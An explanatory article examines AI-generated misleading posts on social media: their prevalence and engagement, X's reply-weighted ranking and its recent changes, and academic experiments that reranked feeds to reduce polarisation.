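The adjusted figures control for the author's followers and account age, the post's topic and tone, whether it had a picture or video, and the month. The adjustment matters because AI-generated posts were about twice as likely to be entertainment, which tends to get more likes and views. Their authors also had fewer followers on average, roughly 596,000 compared with 882,000, so large accounts can't explain the extra reach.

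Despite their reach, the AI-generated posts were less believable than the other misleading posts. The language model placed 77% of them in its lowest category of believability, compared with 62% of the others. Across the whole collection, posts in the lowest category drew more likes and views than more believable ones. People may enjoy sharing obvious fakes, but selection could also produce this pattern, because an absurd post that nobody sees is unlikely to get a note. The model was also given the information that every post had been flagged as misleading, which may have affected its ratings, but human coders largely agreed with it about which of two posts was more believable.

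Drolsbach and colleagues did not count replies, the reactions that matter most for the argument about corrections. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) counted them in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. They matched more than 150,000 notes with the pictures and videos the notes described, and sorted the media into AI-generated, edited, and real with a false caption. They called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. AI-generated pictures were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all picture posts, and the ratio for AI-generated videos was 1.25. For real media with false captions, the ratios were just below 1.

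The extra attention came mostly through likes. Chrysidis and colleagues put reposts, replies and likes on a common scale, then added reposts and replies and subtracted twice the likes, so a high score means that a post drew many reposts and replies relative to its likes. AI-generated posts scored lower than falsely captioned ones for both pictures and videos. Because the index combines replies with reposts, it can't show how far replies alone fell short, but the results don't suggest that AI fakes go viral because people rush to correct them.

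A false caption may be easier to argue about. Someone who recognises an old photograph from another war can reply with its real date and place, while someone who suspects that a picture is AI-made may have no evidence to offer. The timing of the notes fits this explanation, since contributors took a median of 11.3 hours to write the first note on an AI-generated video, compared with 9.1 hours for a falsely captioned one. But once a note existed, raters agreed more often, and about 36% of AI-generated videos ended up with a note they agreed on, compared with 30% of falsely captioned videos.

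Both studies compare one kind of misleading post with another, so an AI-generated picture that does well against old photographs with false captions may still do worse than an honest picture. Neither dataset includes the wrong captions, invented books and mistaken dates that nobody noticed.

### How much of a feed is AI-generated

Estimates of the share of content that is AI-generated range from under 2% to almost 60%. They cover different years and kinds of content, and most count what people published, which can differ greatly from what a ranking algorithm showed users.

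*Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of X posts about the 2024 US election, estimated that AI had produced about 12% of images but only 1.4% of texts. Among users who spread AI images, 10% were responsible for 80% of them.

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran an AI-text detector on comments from 51 popular Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They considered only comments of at least 250 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and counted them as AI-written only when the detector's confidence was at least 99%. By this test, AI text was a marginal part of Reddit, although it reached about 9% in some communities in some months. A forum for teenagers had the highest peak, and the main politics forum never went above 1.3%. The strict test and the early dates both push the estimate down.

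Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. Their detector classified 23.2% of the posts as "AI-generated", its highest category. It had also wrongly put 6.6% of LinkedIn posts written before ChatGPT existed in that category. If it still mislabels human writing at that rate, the real share is about 18%, or somewhat more if it misses some AI posts. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of over 40% for long posts on the site.

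Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages and, after correcting for their detectors' mistakes, estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them and 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, so readers who stay on well-known sites probably see less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

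The highest figure comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, its staff opened a new TikTok account and watched the first 500 videos in its For You feed. They classed 294, or 59%, as AI slop, although one of the report's headings gives the figure as one in three. In a similar test on YouTube Shorts, they classed 104 of 500 as slop. Unlike the academic studies, this test recorded what a ranker showed. But it used only one account on each platform, and the staff decided what counted as slop. A new account also gets generally popular videos, because TikTok has no data yet on what its owner likes.

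| Source | What it covers | When | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Politics* | Election posts on X | 2024 | 12% of images, 1.4% of texts |
| La Cava and colleagues | Long comments in 51 Reddit communities | 2022–2024 | Marginal overall, up to about 9% locally |
| Wu and colleagues | LinkedIn posts of 50 words or more | 2025–2026 | 23%, or about 18% after correction |
| Visokay and colleagues | Public web pages | August 2026 | 24% |
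| Kapwing | First 500 videos for one new account | May 2026 for TikTok | 59% on TikTok, 21% on YouTube Shorts |

In Kapwing's wider sample of 10,742 TikTok videos, the share of slop varied by subject. It was 57% in the children's category, about a third in health, history and science, and under 2% in music and fashion. A platform-wide average would hide these differences, and a ranker that learns what each viewer watches would widen them.

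The studies also differ in what they count. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), which examined TikTok and Instagram search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, counted anything made partly with AI, whatever its quality. Kapwing counted only videos that looked careless or obviously artificial, so its count might leave out a well-made AI film.

Kapwing's examples also show how much the response to a mistake depends on the audience. In one AI-made counting lesson for small children, the numbers don't match the cookies on the screen, and the comments are full of short, meaningless strings of letters. By contrast, adults who watched *Chloe VS History*, an AI-made history series, criticised its inaccuracies.

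### Whether AI posts get more engagement than human ones

On LinkedIn, AI-assisted posts got slightly more engagement than other posts by the same author. Wu and colleagues gave every post an AI score from 0 to 1 and found that a rise of 0.1 went with 1.5% more reactions and comments combined, and 1.9% more comments alone. Scores typically varied by about 0.13, so the usual difference in combined engagement was around 2%.

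Most of this small advantage came from features that a human writer could copy. AI-assisted posts were longer, which accounted for about 60% of the link with engagement, and they contained fewer web links, which accounted for another 34%. They also asked for engagement more often. One example in the data tells readers to comment "TRUST" to receive something. Posts with such requests received about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, while posts that ended with a question received slightly fewer. A LinkedIn author who wants comments can therefore ask for them without planting a mistake.

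La Cava and colleagues found no such advantage overall on Reddit. AI-written comments scored about as well as human comments from the same community and month, and did better in a few cases. Reddit's score is upvotes minus downvotes, so a comment that annoyed people would lose points, whereas an angry reply on LinkedIn adds to a post's engagement total. The Reddit result is therefore better evidence that readers didn't mind the AI text, or didn't recognise it.

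Whether people recognize AI content probably explains some of the remaining conflict between the findings. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which labels disclosing AI content on TikTok reduced engagement, and experiments in which people thought less of a message when they believed AI had helped write it. The LinkedIn posts carried no such label. On X, many people had presumably liked the fakes before a note identified them as fake.

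These comparisons provide little evidence about mistakes, because Wu and colleagues measured how much a post read like AI writing and did not check whether it was correct. A careful author who uses AI to tidy a paragraph scores higher on their scale without making an error.

The LinkedIn data support the earlier point about volume. Wu and colleagues divided each author's posting history into two halves. Authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 posted 10.7% more often in the second half and got 5.6% more engagement per post. Together, these increases raised total engagement by about 17%, with roughly two thirds of the gain coming from posting more. Authors whose AI score fell by at least 0.1 also posted more, by 4.5%, but got 6.4% less engagement per post. The authors chose whether to use AI, so the gains may have another cause. For example, someone who decides to build an audience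 may start using AI, write longer posts and publish more often at the same time.

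## Changes to ranking that weaken the reward

A platform can weaken the reward for provoking replies by lowering the weight on a predicted reply, withholding that weight from some posts, or ranking on something other than reactions. Li and Gao note that X has cut its basic reply weight from 13.5 to 5. Since July 2026, X has also changed which posts benefit most from that weight. Academic researchers have ranked real feeds by what the posts contain.

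### A bonus for friends' posts

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to show people more posts by their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reproduces his post. He explained that the ranking had lacked information about mutuals, so friends had appeared less often in people's replies. As a result, he said, the reply section had come to feel like a "battleground with people you don't recognize", but he did not mention rage bait.

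He did so a month later, after leaving the job. 404 Media had reported the finding by Epstein and colleagues that X's feed learned from angry replies, and Bier answered that this was no longer true. He wrote that the reply predictor had been "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait" and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said X had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had reduced rage bait roughly tenfold.

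The first part of this statement is the best evidence that the loop existed on X. Bier had access to the company's data, and he was conceding the researchers' main point about a product he had run. The second part makes his own work look good, and he did not say how X defined or counted rage bait.

The figure of 15 also doesn't match the code. JOPR found that X adds 15 to the basic reply weight of 5, which makes 20, or four times the basic weight. A fifteenfold boost would have made it 75. Bier probably treated the added 15 as a multiplier.

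The bonus applies only to original posts, and only to the part of the score that comes from replies. A friend's holiday photo that the viewer is unlikely to answer gains very little. Applied to the two invented posts from earlier, with the August weights, the bonus gives these scores:

| Who wrote the post | Accurate post | Post with a visible error |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 0.0093 | 0.0393 |
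| An account the viewer follows | 0.0124 | 0.0524 |
| A mutual | 0.0424 | 0.2324 |

A friend's accurate post now outranks a stranger's mistaken one because X's bonus for friends' posts lowers the reply probability it needs from about 0.74% to 0.18%. The bonus doesn't change the stranger's score, so the stranger's post faces more competition but still gains as much from the mistake.

When two accounts follow each other, the bonus increases the reward for a mistake. The mistaken post scores five and a half times as high as the accurate one, compared with about four times when only the viewer follows the author. Among 10,000 viewers, it would take 44 extra taps on "not interested" to cancel that lead, up from ten. A publisher could exploit this by following back everyone who follows the account. X treats promises to follow everyone who replies as engagement bait, but an account can follow people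 back without promising anything.

### Whether rage bait fell tenfold

Nobody outside X seems to have measured rage bait before and after the change. The closest measure is the share of the feed that comes from followed accounts. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, found in February 2026 that this share was 16% in his For You feed, and two people he persuaded to check found 5% and 11%. Zvi, who follows about 300 accounts, found 27% in April and 37% in the first 300 items after the July change. Other users described a much larger shift, and one put the share at 90%.

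Strangers' posts fell from 73% to 63% of Zvi's feed between April and July, a reduction of about a seventh, far from tenfold. This gives only a rough idea of scale, because he counted a single feed, X may have changed other things in that time, and his count covers everyone he follows, while the bonus covers only mutuals.

If rage bait fell by more than strangers' posts in general, the formula makes that hard to explain. The bonus doesn't change the order of strangers' posts relative to each other, so when friends' posts move up, the lowest-scoring strangers' posts drop out. Rage bait that draws many replies should rank near the top among strangers' posts and be among the last to drop out.

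A tenfold fall is therefore more plausible if something else contributed. X may have cut the basic reply weight at about the same time, since the lower figure became public only in August. The loop may also have run in reverse, because people who see more of their friends' posts may reply to friends instead of strangers, and the predictor then learns to expect fewer replies to strangers. Or Bier may have meant a narrower measure, such as the share of feeds that rage bait dominated. His figure is an insider's report of an internal result, which outsiders can't confirm from the published code.

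### Labels for posts that ask for replies

In late 2026 X began building a way to withhold the reply weight from particular posts. On 19 November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Grok, X's language model, assigns them in its spam check, regardless of account size. X says that when a post has the reply label, predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". The share label removes the credit for copied links and direct messages, and the click label does the same for clicks. A post that gets the reply label also gets the click label.

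The labels were switched off when X added them. In its early December release, the system began looking them up for the top 200 candidate posts each time it builds a feed. The public code doesn't include the last switch, which makes the ranker ignore the predicted replies. The rule is probably live, since X would have little reason to fetch 200 sets of labels it doesn't use, but outsiders can't confirm it.

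If it is live, it stops replies from raising the score of any post that gets the label. Under the August weights, the invented post with a visible error would fall from 0.0524 to −0.0076, because nearly all of its score came from replies. A negative score would rank it below almost everything else the viewer might see. Li and Gao proposed the opposite, a gate that cuts the scores of posts that are not expected to draw replies.

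But the label targets requests for replies, such as "Comment TRUST and I'll send you the guide," and a post with a mistake usually makes no such request. To catch a map that puts Slovenia where Slovakia should be, Grok would have to check the map and then decide that the error is a form of bait, and X's description of the label doesn't cover that.

The label could even make planted mistakes more attractive. Asking for comments has been the easier tactic, and LinkedIn posts that do it get many more of them. If X stops counting replies to such requests, publishers who want replies will have to get them without asking, and an obvious error is one way to do that. There is no evidence yet that publishers have switched to planting errors, but the labels are only weeks old.

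Grok will also mislabel some honest posts. Somebody who asks for a good vet in Leeds wants replies as much as an engagement farmer does. Facebook dealt with this in 2017 by exempting requests for help. If Grok treats the vet question as bait, the question loses the part of its score most likely to get it shown to someone who knows the answer.

### Labels on the replies themselves

X has other labels for replies. "Fast reply spam" covers a reply posted seconds after a stranger's post that didn't mention the person replying. "llm slop" covers replies that appear to be AI-written, especially beneath large accounts, and another label covers gibberish. These labels last 30 days and limit the reply's reach. Earlier in the year, X had also restricted replies posted through its API, the interface for outside software, because of AI-generated spam, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming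 AI slop with API reply limits* (2026).

X's "llm slop" label limits machine-written replies. Without it, a publisher could generate the first few replies to a post and let people join in. The label does not affect an AI-written post that contains a wrong date. It is unclear whether X still trains the reply predictor on replies that carry the label.

These rules can also catch corrections. A pharmacist who sees a wrong dose and answers at once is replying within seconds to a stranger who never mentioned them, which fits the fast-reply label. X has exempted some replies from the labels. Since 24 November the labels have skipped a reply to a post that mentions the person replying, and since early December they have also skipped a reply to someone who has just replied to that person. The author of the wrong post can therefore answer the pharmacist without being labelled, but neither exemption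 covers the pharmacist's first correction. A week before the second exemption, X's test code still treated back-and-forth replies as ones to label.

Large accounts are exempt from the limits on coordinated reply spam. *Demoted, but not labelled* (onyxdigital, 2026) examines the part of the August code that decides whether a reply is coordinated spam and whether to attach a label that limits it. Another post by onyxdigital (2026) lists a threshold of 1,000 followers and exemptions for highly connected accounts and for those with a grey badge, which X gives to government bodies. The blog is one person's reading of the code, but its description of the exemptions matches X's later releases.

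JOPR describes the same trade-off in the rules for recommending strangers' posts. X tunes some of its spam classifiers for high recall, which catches as much spam as possible but raises more false alarms. It applies them to strangers' posts but not to posts from followed accounts, so a false alarm hides a post only from people who never asked to see it. This works badly for corrections, because most people who see a stranger's mistake don't follow the person correcting it. Some of the people affected can see their labels in Under the Hood, a tool X is piloting.

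### Likes as a test for new posts

X has also made likes count for more in choosing which new posts reach strangers. In August the system could lift one new post to about the sixteenth place in a feed if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. By early December the limit had risen to 50,000 followers, and early likes decided which post got the place. A post can compete for it only during its first two hours or first 200 views. In the invented example the mistaken post gets half as many likes as the accurate one, so it would usually lose the place to the accurate one, however many people corrected it.

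Another rule is in the code but switched off. It would impose a 70% cut on a stranger's post that gets more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity", presumably on the theory that people repost things that anger them without liking them. It looks like a crude test of quality. Among the posts that Li and Gao matched on engagement, those linking to unreliable publishers averaged about 46 reposts per 100 likes and those linking to mainstream ones about 40, so the rule would have caught typical posts from both groups. It also ignores replies, so it would miss a post that people respond to only by replying with corrections.

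A third unused rule would show only the best-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image. That would hurt publishers who post the same AI picture from many accounts, though they can generate a slightly different version for each.

### LinkedIn, Threads and a proposal for X

Other platforms have made similar changes. LinkedIn has a "Seems like AI slop" button, and Threads demotes rage bait. Neither platform has a public formula like X's, so it is unknown how much either step changes a post's reach.

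The LinkedIn button gives annoyed readers something to do other than comment. Most of the sceptical comments that Miskolczi collected were general complaints about fakery, and every one still counted as engagement. Pressing the button sends a signal that the ranker can subtract. But people will also press it on posts that merely sound like AI, which may hurt human writers with a formal style. Even the detector that Wu and colleagues used on LinkedIn sometimes mistook human writing for AI. The button also records an opinion about style, so readers could flag a clumsy but accurate post and miss an invented statistic in a smoothly written one.

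Demoting rage bait also misses calm, polite posts that contain errors, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. Most AI text is calm and polite.

Zvi's more direct proposal for X is to have Grok read every reply and judge whether its writer is glad or sorry that the original post exists. Unhappy replies would then add less to the post's score, or lower it. In the invented example, 0.2% of viewers reply to the mistaken post for ordinary reasons and another 1% reply to correct it. If the corrections added nothing, the post would score 0.0024, well below the accurate post's 0.0124, and the mistake would no longer be rewarded.

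Objections can be wrong. When X users asked Grok to check a post and it gave a clear verdict, it rated the post true about half the time. Under Zvi's rule, a crowd that disbelieved an accurate report could push it down the ranking by objecting. X would also need to predict friendly and hostile replies separately for each viewer, and give each type its own weight.

### Six months of other rankings

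Researchers who can't change a platform's formula can still change what appears on a volunteer's screen. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that fetched the first few dozen items of each feed, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed the list that came back. The 9,386 participants were randomly assigned to the platform's normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. A panel of academics chose three of the alternatives in a competition, and the researchers added the two that only reorder posts.

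| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that cut against party stereotypes | Lower, not significant | Up |
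| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant | Down |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044 | Up |

The polarisation figures are in standard deviations of an index that compares how people feel about their own party and the other one. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027. On a scale from 0 to 100 for warmth towards each party, the gap between the two ratings narrowed by 1.5 points, roughly as much as it has widened in the United States over two and a half years. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

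The effect is small and was one of three significant results among the main outcomes. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being, support for political violence or empathy with the other side. But the estimates for all five rankings point the same way, which would be unlikely by chance alone. Several earlier experiments run with Meta, including ones that restored chronological feeds or removed reshared posts, found no effect on polarisation.

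Engagement changed only modestly. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The gain on X suggests that its own ranking was not the best possible one for holding attention, though one alternative, Diverse Approval, reduced time there. These figures cover only time in a desktop browser, and the study did not measure advertising, which platforms also care about.

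Participants with altered feeds gave slightly worse answers, by 0.038 standard deviations, to four questions about their recent experience, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Most of the drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The version that moved toxic posts down did not significantly worsen the answers, so it was the only one of the five that clearly reduced polarisation without clearly making users' experience worse.

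The experiment shows how easily a classifier can go wrong. The researchers built their two reordering rankings from Google's Perspective API, a set of models that rate the tone of a text, and had to drop several of the models. One meant to detect nuance mostly detected long comments, and those for profanity, flirtation and sexual content flagged too much constructive writing. Because the models rate only text, the extension also left photos and videos without captions where they were, which would have included an uncaptioned AI-made picture of a weeping farmer.

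None of the five rankings was designed to remove errors, and the study suggests they would not have helped much. In each survey, participants judged whether five news headlines were true. The researchers had altered two of them to be false. None of the rankings, including the one that added reliable news, significantly improved participants' scores.

The two reordering rankings may also have helped by reordering comments. A reply that explains why a dose is wrong should rate higher for reasoning than an insult. If so, readers would have found the correction sooner, but Stray and colleagues did not report on this.

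The study also can't show how publishers would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Only the volunteers' feeds were altered, so nobody who posted rage bait lost a noticeable number of views. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, since creators would write for the new ranking. That is plausible, but publishers would also learn to game it, for instance by asking a language model to add compassionate language to the same post.

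### Moving hostile posts on X

In an earlier experiment, published in Science in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour, and some participants saw fewer of these posts while others saw more. According to Stray and colleagues, the difference in feelings towards the other party was about 2.1 points out of 100, close to the 1.5 points in their own experiment.

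Because the experiment moved hostile posts both up and down the feed, it is strong evidence that they affect how people feel about their opponents. A related earlier test, cited in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gives some indication of the effect on engagement. It moved down posts with anti-democratic attitudes and found no measurable loss. The experiment's ten days were too short to show whether people would gradually stop using a calmer feed.

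Hostile posts and posts with errors overlap only in part, so ranking hostile posts lower would not have demoted every error. A fake quotation from a hated politician might have moved down because it expresses contempt, but a post that mislabelled a volcano would have stayed where it was.

### Ranking by stated values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* lets the viewer decide what the feed favours. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post and gives it a score from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values in Schwartz's list. The viewer sets a weight from −1 to 1 for each value, and the post's score is the sum of the products:

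score = (weight on caring × caring in the post) + (weight on tradition × tradition in the post) + …

This is the same kind of weighted sum that X uses, but it scores the post's content instead of the viewer's predicted reactions. If a viewer sets caring to 1 and everything else to 0, a strongly caring post gets 6 points, and if they set caring to −1, it gets −6. Predicted replies aren't in the sum, so corrections can't raise a post within this ranking. They could still help a post get into the ranking, because the researchers reordered posts that X's own ranking had already picked.

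The first experiment tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a value that mattered to them. Each of the 141 participants, all US users of X, saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by that value. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognition varied from 100% for power, which only four people judged, to 47% for avoiding upsetting others.

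In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Almost all of this drop came with the second slider. Among people free to use all 19 sliders, the order of the new feed had almost no relation to X's engagement ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

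Each person used the controls in a single session, so the study doesn't show whether they would keep using such a feed, spend less time on it or engage with it less. The tool was also new to them, and there was a small bonus for recognising their feeds.

The list of values doesn't include accuracy. The feeds that people designed contained more posts expressing care for others, and the flawed AI pictures that Miskolczi collected, of forgotten birthdays and proud elderly bakers, were made to express the same sentiment. A value-based ranking would probably score them well despite their mistakes, because the model rates a post's sentiment and not whether the people in it are real.

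### Feeds full of friends and agreement

Several of these changes reduce anger by reducing contact with people who disagree. After X's July change, some users complained that they saw only mutuals. One, who follows more than 2,000 accounts, would have preferred a "90/10" split. Epstein, a co-author of the paper on stated values, told 404 Media that feeds that show people only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he guessed that many people would choose some variety if asked.

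The paper proposes that a platform could limit how far any user can push a value from its normal prevalence, so that nobody could completely silence an opposing value. It could also mix in posts that express other values but that people across the divide appreciate. Diverse Approval used an approach close to the second idea and was the only ranking that reduced the time people spent on X, although the researchers had not systematically validated the model that chose its posts.

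A ranking that shows posts mainly to like-minded people also keeps false posts away from opponents, who are the readers most likely to notice and dispute mistakes. A false post then misses the extra reach that angry corrections might have given it, but the people who still see it don't see those corrections.
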